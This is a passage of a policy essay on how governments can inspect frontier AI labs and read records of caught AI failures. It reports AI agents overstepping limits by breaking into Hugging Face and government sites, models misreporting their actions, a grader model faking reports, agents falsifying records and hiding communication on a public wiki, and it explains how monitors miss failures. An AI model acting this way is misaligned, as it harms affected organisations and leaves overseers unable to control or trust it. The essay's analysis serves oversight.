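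The companies found it harder to negotiate outside reviews than to promise them. Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic then became more open, and on 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had started work. OpenAI named its four assessors a month later, and the two companies' terms differ a good deal.

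| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and safety case documents |
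| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | OpenAI approves employees in advance | OpenAI approves researchers in advance |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions, though not because a finding is unfavourable | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to what Amodei promised. OpenAI's pilots do not match Altman's pledge, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of assessors and is glad that it invited them voluntarily, but he too concludes that the arrangement falls short of the pledge.

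OpenAI's rule about conversations may matter more than the length of the visits. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Feynman learned much of what he knew about the shuttle by asking engineers. Under this rule, he couldn't have published their estimates unless NASA confirmed them or he could prove that the engineers held them. The rule keeps rumours out of a report, and Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, but readers wouldn't learn what was left out.

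MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This prevents a worried engineer from taking a warning directly to an outsider who can understand it. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

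The ban on publishing results about internal models is the term that conflicts most with Chan's warning. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If it finds something alarming, the board committee will learn of it but the public won't, and the published terms don't provide for telling a government.

OpenAI's other two assessors, METR and Goodfire, have different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within that run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this is less expansive than the alignment assessment METR had proposed. (Mother Jones also has an interest, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Goodfire, which studies models' internal computations, will mainly help OpenAI's own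 researchers find and fix faults in training. This work is useful, but Goodfire will be acting more as a supplier than an inspector.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, which has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, which also mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against this kind of tie. Transluce, by contrast, takes no money from OpenAI, though it does receive computing power, equipment and a place to work. Both companies still choose who inspects them, which gives evaluators who want to be invited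 back a reason to soften their criticism.

Access is also of little use without enough people to analyze what it provides. Three researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. They spent six days on site over three visits and had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

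Evaluators may soon have common rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a body to set standards for the industry, and Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI wanted such standards with or without government support. OpenAI has also published the principles it wants assessors to follow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of them would give a company time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings, as security researchers commonly do for software makers. A government would want to know whether its officials would hear of the findings at once or only when they were published.

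An industry body can raise standards if a regulator backs it. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and grades them in private. A utility that ignores a bad grade must still answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut the plant down. The United States has no such regulator to back an AI standards body. Experts told the Associated Press that the companies' warnings also help them set the terms of their own supervision (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026)). Anthropic answers that it has called for regulation for years, and Lehane himself complains that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules".

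### What governments can demand

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of each board oversee safety. Vellante (2026) points out in *The AI control gap* that the accord creates no penalties and no public authority with mandatory access. A company could carry on even after an evaluator reported a grave fault. The accord does give officials a public promise to hold the companies to, and OpenAI cited the accord when announcing its four assessors.

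Several laws go further.

| Law | What a developer must do | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and report critical incidents within 15 days | Seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish its safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | Supervise through a new state office and seek penalties |
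| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo an annual outside audit from 2028 | Act on what the auditors report |
| The EU's AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | Since August 2026, demand documents, test models, fine companies and order a model off the EU market |

SB 53 bears directly on Chan's concern, because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the law gives officials no power to go in and check those summaries, and a $1 million penalty is small for these companies. The attorney general can still sue under other laws. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state uses "loss of control" loosely,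 since people stopped the Hugging Face agents. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over its records, but only after something has gone wrong.

Illinois has the strongest requirement for regular outside checks, but an audit in 2028 will come too late for the models of 2026 and 2027. Two California bills that had passed the legislature by September would help create a profession of auditors. SB 813 would have the state designate qualified assessors, and AB 1405 would require auditors to register and meet standards of independence. OpenAI backed both, though it had earlier declined to endorse some of that session's bills.

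The European Commission has the widest formal powers. It can appoint independent experts to test a model, ask for access to its source code, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. But developers' duties mainly apply to models they put on the European market, and the training happens elsewhere. The Commission could bar an American model from that market but could not make the company switch it off in California.

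Britain's AI Security Institute has skilled staff but depends on others' willingness to give it access to models. It tested Astra before release and found the attacks on outside suppliers described earlier. Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute access. Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a senior official who told Politico, "they're American companies and this has been our policy". Britain can therefore lose the ability to inspect a frontier model because of a decision in Washington on which it has no vote.

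The American government has found ways to stop a release. In the summer of 2026, the Commerce Department resorted to an export law to hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for a time. Representative Ted Lieu called this embarrassing, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), and has proposed a bill that would make developers report incidents and prepare responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay from that June by a former White House staffer, argues that the supposedly voluntary testing of new models had become a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. A government in that position can block a model without being able to say what would make it safe, and blocking the release does nothing about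 the copies that the company runs internally.

CAISI, which tests models under voluntary agreements, ought to supply the missing expertise. According to the same essay, the administration fired CAISI's new head, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of hiring him, and the remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Mythos. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, gives two reasons why CAISI would struggle to recruit: nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, for pay that universities can't match, and most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them.

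### What China's government can see

China requires more of its developers by law. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Officials may inspect the service, and the company must then explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works, and provide technical help. No federal law gives American officials a comparable general right.

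The Chinese state also has people inside some companies. The Communist Party maintains organisations in private firms, and in 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1 percent stake in a key ByteDance subsidiary and a seat on its board. Beijing may therefore learn of a change in a company's plans sooner than Washington would.

It is less clear that Beijing would learn that a company was losing control of a model. The security assessment mostly concerns a model's output, starting with content that threatens the state, and a model that would sabotage its monitors could still pass. The Interim Measures also exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they largely don't cover the internal use that worries Chan and Manning. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 addresses loss of control, but only as guidance. A party official on a board hears about a fault from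 managers, like any other director. Where bad news can end a career, each person in the reporting chain may be less likely to pass it on than in a company whose engineers can resign and write about it.

### What an inspector would need

Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the inspectors whom bank regulators station permanently in the largest banks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). But METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and lacks the authority of a bank inspector, who works for the state, has a legal right to see the bank's records, and belongs to an agency that can order the bank to stop what it is doing.

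Inspectors would need access to internal models, training runs and monitoring records, and would need to be able to speak privately with any employee. The company should not be able to withdraw this access when the findings are unfavourable. The state could bind its inspectors to secrecy so that companies would have little reason to withhold information.

Inspectors need skill as much as access, as the invented example shows. A direct line from engineers to an inspector cut the chance of an unreported fault from 6.2 to 2.2 percent, but only because someone had noticed the fault. If people and monitors notice only half of all serious faults, the chance of an unreported fault when the minister hears nothing is 6.3 percent, even with the direct line. Inspectors who can't find faults themselves would lose nearly all the benefit of the shorter chain. They would need to run their own experiments,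 with enough computing power and enough colleagues that they don't have to leave the reading to unreliable AI agents.

The state could choose the inspectors and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers, as American regulators do with national banks, so that no inspector's income depended on pleasing one company. Inspectors would also need some independence from ministers. An administration that has staked its policy on winning a race might not welcome a report that its leading company should stop, and CAISI's experience suggests how quickly an office can lose its leader. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

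Inspections carry little weight unless someone has the power to stop work. On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to require embedded evaluators and to let the government temporarily halt the development of a model that has become too powerful to contain easily. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made such legislation more likely. The power would have to cover training and internal use, and officials would need to be able to use it quickly, because a court could take months to consider what an agent does in an afternoon. It would also need a published standard, to tell companies beforehand which results would stop a run and to prevent ministers from using the power against firms they disliked.

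Inspectors with access and legal power can still fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve already had 31 unresolved warnings on file. They had access to the bank, had found many of its problems and had the legal power to require changes, but they didn't act forcefully or soon enough.

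## What a record of caught failures proves

Silicon Valley Bank's 31 unresolved warnings showed both that its supervisors could find problems and that the bank had many of them. A caught failure of an AI model is unwanted behaviour that someone detected, before or after it did harm. It is similarly ambiguous, because it shows that detection worked but also that prevention failed. Developers had a long record of such failures by late 2026. A government needs some idea of how many failures nobody caught before it can treat that record as a reason for trust or for alarm.

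### The failures of 2026

The table lists the main cases roughly in the order they happened. A dash means the reports discussed below give no date or name.

| What happened | Who noticed | When the developer learned | When those affected learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests, from April | Anthropic reported it | By 30 July | — | 30 July |
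| OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board for about two months | The wiki's moderators, then outside researchers | Weeks before September, according to Reuters | June | 4 September |
| OpenAI's long-running model evaded restrictions during limited internal use | OpenAI | By early July | — | 20 July |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June | OpenAI, in a later review | Between late July and 10 September | 10 September | September |
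| An OpenAI model spent cryptocurrency without permission on 26 June | OpenAI | September | — | October |
| About 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | 19 to 20 July | By 13 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role on 21 July) |
| Agents from Meta and Google were involved in other actual or attempted breaches | Meta reported its own | — | — | Meta's by late August, Google's by late September |
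| Models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | AISI | — | — | — |
| An OpenAI agent in training got past internet restrictions on 20 September | OpenAI | September | — | By 25 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its actions and exceeded its authority in tests | OpenAI | Before release | Nobody outside was affected | 28 September |

In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the attack before the developer did. According to Dubach, Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. Meanwhile, the agents had taken over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and an alert about that activity on 19 July led the company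 to investigate.

OpenAI had signs of trouble about six weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided to let the evaluation continue. Noticing a failure is of little use if nobody understands it or stops it.

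Other failures took months to come to light. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal in June. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* reports that OpenAI told his government only on 10 September, at least 72 days later, and that the company found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) reports that OpenAI began publishing reports under a new disclosure framework in mid-September, starting with six cases. A month later its disclosure page listed 19. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months afterwards.

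GPT-6.1 Astra is a better case for the developer, because OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was more deceptive than Astra and did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. It would also continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI scrapped the release but hoped to train later models from the same base. Giving up a release costs money, so the decision is better evidence that OpenAI will act on bad results than a promise would be. But a model that misbehaves openly in tests is the easiest kind to catch.

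Catching a failure doesn't always undo it. OpenAI told its long-running model to post some results only on the company's internal chat, but the model also published them on a public website. OpenAI quickly took the post down, but competitors working on the same programming problem had already copied the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. That did no harm, but if the post had contained a dangerous secret, nobody could have taken it back.

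### What the count leaves out

The number of flags for Astra and Sol depended on the detection rate as well as on the models' behaviour, and so does any count of caught failures. For n runs, a failure rate r per run and a detection rate d, the average is

> caught failures = n × r × d.

The count reveals only r × d, so ten caught failures could be ten out of ten or ten out of a hundred.

The number of caught failures also changes when monitoring changes, even if the models behave as before. If models fail 100 times in one year and monitors catch 20 percent, the record lists 20 failures. If models fail 50 times the next year and better monitors catch 80 percent, it lists 40, twice as many even though the models failed half as often. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, so a longer record in 2027 would not necessarily mean that its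 models had become worse.

A public record also depends on disclosure. If a company discloses half of what it catches, outsiders see only n × r × d × 0.5. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its role in the wiki case only after Reuters had published the story. Employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. That argument has some merit. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the European reporting deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and the wiki incident doesn't fit neatly into either category.

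People also count different things. The Hugging Face break-in can be counted as one incident or as 700 misbehaving agents. OpenAI's page listed 19 incidents, California's lawsuit alleges 80, and Mowshowitz writes that Florida's attorney general sought an emergency order against the company over "tens of thousands of incidents". All of these numbers could be correct, but a government can't compare them until it knows what was counted in each case.

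One way to estimate d is to stage failures and count how many the monitors catch. If they catch 45 out of 50 staged failures, d is about 90 percent, and catching 18 real failures would suggest that about 20 occurred. This works only if the staged failures are as hard to notice as real ones.

OpenAI ran a similar test by applying its current monitor to records of the Hugging Face incident, and found that the monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke in. But OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at catching that kind of behaviour. The result is therefore good evidence that the monitor would catch a repeat of the incident, but weak evidence that it would catch something new.

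Monitors also miss whatever they don't watch. AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that an OpenAI monitor reviewed tens of millions of internal coding sessions and caught every incident employees had reported, and others they had not. That record covers only the sessions the monitor reviewed, and OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning did not cover the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. If monitors catch 95 percent of failures in the 60 percent of activity they cover, and failures are equally common elsewhere, they catch only 57 percent of all failures.

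### How a second detector helps

If two groups search independently, the fish-counting method, capture-recapture, can also estimate how many failures nobody has caught. In an invented example, a company's monitors find 20 failures, outside researchers find 15, and six appear on both lists.

The company had caught six of the outsiders' 15 failures, or 40 percent. If those 15 are a fair sample of all the failures, the company caught about 40 percent of the total, so the total is

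> N ≈ (20 × 15) / 6 = 50.

The two groups have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different failures, so an estimated 21 remain unseen. The estimate is rough because the overlap is so small. A standard 95 percent interval for the total runs from the 29 failures already found to about 67. But without the outsiders, the company would have only its list of 20 and no estimate of the total.

The estimate is too low if both groups tend to find the same failures. Suppose outsiders are k times as likely to find a failure the company has caught as they are to find an average one. The overlap is then k times as large as it would be if the two searches were independent, so the estimate is the true total divided by k. If k is 2, the same counts of 20, 15 and six would come from 100 failures, 71 of them still unseen. Failures that neither group can find don't affect the estimate, which would still be 50 if there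 were another thousand of them.

In an extreme example, OpenAI's monitor caught everything that its employees had reported, so the formula implies that the monitor missed nothing. But employees mostly report what they happen to notice, and a monitor is likely to catch conspicuous failures too, so both could have missed every subtle one. Two monitors that both read a model's written reasoning would also tend to miss the same failures when the model left something out of that reasoning.

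Detectors can themselves be unreliable. In the most recent case on OpenAI's page, from 6 October, an AI model that the company uses as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its evaluation findings. In one of the June cases, a grader did not consistently treat a model's unauthorised access to data as a problem. Three outside researchers studied the Hugging Face break-in and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the records the researchers checked, though only on a small scale (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Any two detectors that relied on those records could have been misled in the same way.

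Outsiders who search the public internet are a more independent second detector because they don't depend on company records. The research group Nightingale exposed the wiki incident. Within days, independent researchers had linked the agents to at least 12 more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). Transluce, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, found an agent's failed attempt to hack a US Education Department website. When the story broke, OpenAI confirmed two other incidents on government sites but was still investigating the Education Department one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*.

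Customers' reactions can also reveal failures. OpenAI looks for conversations in which users become unhappy, and finds that its models are about twice as likely to break its behavior rules in these conversations as in others. This method starts from what users notice instead of what a monitor looks for, so it may find different failures. But it can't find failures that occur during training, when there are no customers.

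Matching the lists is hard in practice. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that Transluce could not clearly attribute some of the activity it found to OpenAI. In the invented case, if the lists shared eight failures but researchers recognised only six, they would estimate a total of 50 instead of about 38. The estimate is also too high if the groups look in different places. Outsiders see only what leaves traces in public, and a company's monitors may cover mostly internal work.

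Nobody outside OpenAI can do the calculation for 2026, because it requires a list of all the cases the company caught before outsiders told it about them, including unpublished ones. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control* reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations possibly affected by its agents, and has kept many of their names private at their request. A regulator could ask OpenAI and the outside researchers for their full lists, with dates of discovery, and match them in confidence.

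### Whether failures are becoming rarer

A government may care less about the exact number of failures than about whether it is falling. Engineers call this reliability growth, and look for it by asking whether failures become rarer at constant exposure, meaning the same number of comparable opportunities to fail. A common model is

> N(t) = a × tᵇ,

where N(t) is the number of failures in the first t runs. If b is below 1, failures are becoming rarer. For example, if a system fails 16 times in its first million runs and 32 times in its first four million, b is 0.5, and the failure rate halves each time the number of runs quadruples. After four million runs, the rate is down to about four per million. On the same curve, the system would need 64 million runs to reach one failure per million, and 64 trillion to reach one per billion. Like a run of clean tests, a falling failure rate can support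 only modest claims.

Most of OpenAI's disclosed incidents date from May and June, but this does not establish that its record has improved, because failures from the autumn may not have been found yet. Three of the four cases it disclosed in mid-October happened in June, and the company did not learn of them until August or September. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with the latest weeks of an outbreak, when cases have occurred but reports have not yet arrived.

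OpenAI has also reduced its models' exposure by cutting them off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and by pausing some training in August and September. This makes escapes less likely, which is valuable, but fewer escapes under tighter containment don't show that the models are less inclined to escape. The number of failures also depends on the kind of task. On the agents' message board, 93 percent of the tasks discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A company could reduce such failures by setting fewer impossible tasks, and the failures might return when customers set some.

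Counts from outside the companies have the same problem. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a review of more than 180,000 transcripts that found 698 incidents related to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues an aim its users don't share. Credible incidents rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026, while online discussion of scheming rose 1.7-fold, so increased discussion probably doesn't explain all of the growth. But if people were running five times as many agents by March, the failure rate per agent would not have risen.

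AISI's figures are more useful because they include the number of runs. Ten of 122 runs had unsanctioned actions, or about 8 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 4.5 to 14 percent. OpenAI notes that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off cyber safeguards in tests where OpenAI's models misbehaved, so such results are not estimates for ordinary use. But if AISI repeated the same tests under the same conditions on next year's models, it could see whether the rate had fallen.

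Reliability growth normally means that one system improves as engineers repair it, but AI developers keep replacing their systems. Astra behaved better than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests, but GPT-6.1 Astra then behaved worse than Astra. Improvement from one model to the next is therefore weak evidence about how a third will behave.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, counts at least three completely distinct alignment failures at OpenAI. In the first, an older model, GPT-4o, flattered its users because the company had trained it on their approval. If each failure has a new cause, repairing the last one does little to prevent the next. But the same history could mean that the repairs worked, because a developer that repaired nothing would presumably see the old failures recur.

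### When near-misses breed complacency

People may also draw the wrong lesson from a failure that turns out well. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager in a story about a space mission. Depending on the version, the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure partly by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager whose mission failed.

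In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about earlier near-misses chose riskier options than people who did not. Those who knew felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. The studies tested individuals judging space missions and similar problems, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to AI companies. But they fit NASA's history, in which foam struck the space shuttle on many flights without disaster before one piece fatally damaged *Columbia*'s wing.

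The Hugging Face break-in was more than a near-miss because it did real damage, but luck may have limited the harm. Wijk and his co-authors found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer worked. Their activity fell sharply, partly because many of their runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators, and partly because they had found little that would help them fool the scorer. Neither was the result of OpenAI's safeguards. A government that took comfort from the limited damage would make the same mistake as the people who praised the lucky manager.

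Before the break-in, OpenAI's staff saw warning signs, repaired the immediate fault and resumed the evaluations, much as these experiments would predict. In July, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* praised the company for pausing its long-running model and describing the failures in detail. But he also wrote that "we have become numb to all this", since people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when the misalignment gets in the way of the next release.

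OpenAI took the break-in itself more seriously, calling it a "warning shot" and pausing its largest planned training run. One of the outside investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence, agreed that it was a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. Describing the event this way may help. Tinsley and Dillon, working with Matthew Cronin, later found in experiments that people take more precautions after a near-miss if they see it as a disaster that almost happened rather than one they avoided. People may find it hard to keep seeing events that way as disclosures become routine.

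### What a reassuring record would look like

A long list of caught failures could be part of a reassuring record if the developer found nearly all of them quickly and before anyone else did, and found fewer per run over time.

| Question | Record that would raise confidence | Record in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How many chances did models have to fail? | Runs counted by type of task and level of access | Available for some tests, such as AISI's, but the 19 disclosed incidents are only a list of cases |
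| What share did monitors catch? | Rates from staged failures and independent searches | OpenAI tested its monitor on an incident it already knew about |
| Who noticed first? | Nearly always the developer | Hugging Face and the wiki's moderators noticed before OpenAI responded |
| How long did it take? | Minutes or hours | Eight days for the Hugging Face break-in, and over two months for the cryptocurrency payment |
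| Did the developer see it coming? | It predicted the kinds and rates of failure | OpenAI's tests missed new kinds in its long-running model |
| Is the rate falling? | Fewer failures per run as models improve | Better from Sol to Astra, then worse with GPT-6.1 Astra |

Who noticed a failure first may be the easiest of these for an outsider to check. Suppose a government can't tell whether a company is a good detector, which catches 90 percent of its failures, or a poor one, which catches 30 percent. Outsiders then find ten failures by an independent method, and the company can prove that it had already caught nine of them. A good detector is about 2,800 times as likely as a poor one to produce that result. If the company had caught only four of the ten, a poor detector would be about 1,450 times as likely as a good one to produce the result. Ten well-documented cases could therefore be enough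 to show which kind of detector the company is, if the outsiders' search was independent and the company could not backdate its list.

OpenAI's record looks better since September. It stopped the training run in which an agent got past its internet restrictions, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release, and disclosed the October grader incident within ten days. However, any October failure that was public by mid-October must have come to light quickly, because those that take longer to surface were still unknown. A fairer test would be to wait a year and see how many more October failures have surfaced.

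METR wants independent investigators to be able to reproduce an incident on the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Searching the training data would show how often a failure occurred before anyone recognised it, which is the figure the present record most lacks.

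### How the company and its critics read the record

OpenAI argues that developers learn to control models by using them carefully. It says no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so a company should give a new model to a few people, watch it closely, pause when something goes wrong and turn each failure into a new test. After its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations that had caused trouble with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity.

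On 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access to the model several weeks earlier. The claim may well have been true, because it covered one model's internal use and not the cybersecurity evaluations. But anyone who took it as a sign of how well the whole company was controlling its models would have been badly misled.

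Critics doubt that outsiders have seen enough to judge. The METR and Redwood inquiry covered little more than the week of the break-in and excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared it to a plane crash investigation in which someone had already destroyed the wreckage. But Wijk and colleagues, who received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts from OpenAI, thought the exercise set an excellent precedent.

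David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that the next such failure would be different because the agents would be more intelligent. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports a similar view among researchers, who doubt that better security alone will prevent such incidents as agents become more capable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, goes further and says that "significant loss of control events" are already happening, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI did lose control of part of its infrastructure for a time, but people regained it.

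The disagreement is mostly about future failures. OpenAI's method of learning from mistakes works if people can notice a failure and repair the damage, as they have so far. The record supports the company's claim that it can catch a failure it has seen before, but gives much less reason to think it would catch a new kind in time. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. The company suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make models harder to manipulate, but it isn't sure. Until it knows the cause, it can't tell whether a repair has fixed the underlying problem or only this instance of it.

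## Disagreement among experts and between rival states

Experts disagree about where the same record of failures leads. Some of the people who know frontier models best think AI may kill everybody within ten years, while others call that a fantasy. A government has to work out how much this disagreement should lower its confidence in its own developers.

### What the experts are estimating

The experts' estimates are hard to compare because they concern different events. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the figures below for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, and for Dario Amodei. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

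| Expert | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | The most likely outcome | Everyone dies |
| Paul Christiano | About a coin flip | AI takes over, if developers build it as fast and as easily as they can |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10 to 20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
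| Rohin Shah | Plausible, but not what he expects by default | Catastrophic misalignment |
| Gary Marcus | No credible scenario in the near term | Human extinction |

Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems running the world as people do now, with anyone who wanted to stop them as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. He says any estimate of the odds is subjective, because he has no quantitative model or similar past cases to draw on. His coin-flip estimate assumes that developers take the fastest path, so it is consistent with the 15 percent over three years that he gave in September. He thinks training produces models that pursue high scores and will cheat to get them. According to Rob Wiblin's summary, Christiano believes the Hugging Face break-in followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat humans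 as obstacles or try to seize full control.

Christiano's main job is to run the Alignment Research Center, which is looking for a theoretical fallback in case today's alignment methods fail, so his work matters more if he is right. But he also sits on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI, which gives him a reason not to alarm people about its products.

Hubinger calls the risk from today's models low, according to MyJoyOnline, and he wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025, that most of them are pretty well aligned. He expects trouble when models do work too complicated for people to check and when developers train them on long tasks. Training a model to run a business for years, for example, would reward it for gathering resources, gaining influence and protecting itself. If the model developed aims of its own, it would have a reason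 to fake good behaviour, and training would then no longer correct those aims.

In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance that such long-term training would cause a catastrophic problem at 20 to 25 percent. For training that accidentally brings out a malicious character, he put it at 10 to 15 percent. He has since lowered his estimate for misalignment that arises from pretraining alone from 5 to 10 percent down to 1 to 5 percent. If the three dangers are independent, the midpoints of his ranges imply roughly a one in three chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophic problem. That is compatible with his figure for extinction, since a catastrophic problem need not kill everyone or arrive within ten years.

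Axios reports that some people took Hubinger's warning for fear marketing, because it came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. However, he also said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control, and a company trying to attract investors would be unlikely to advertise that.

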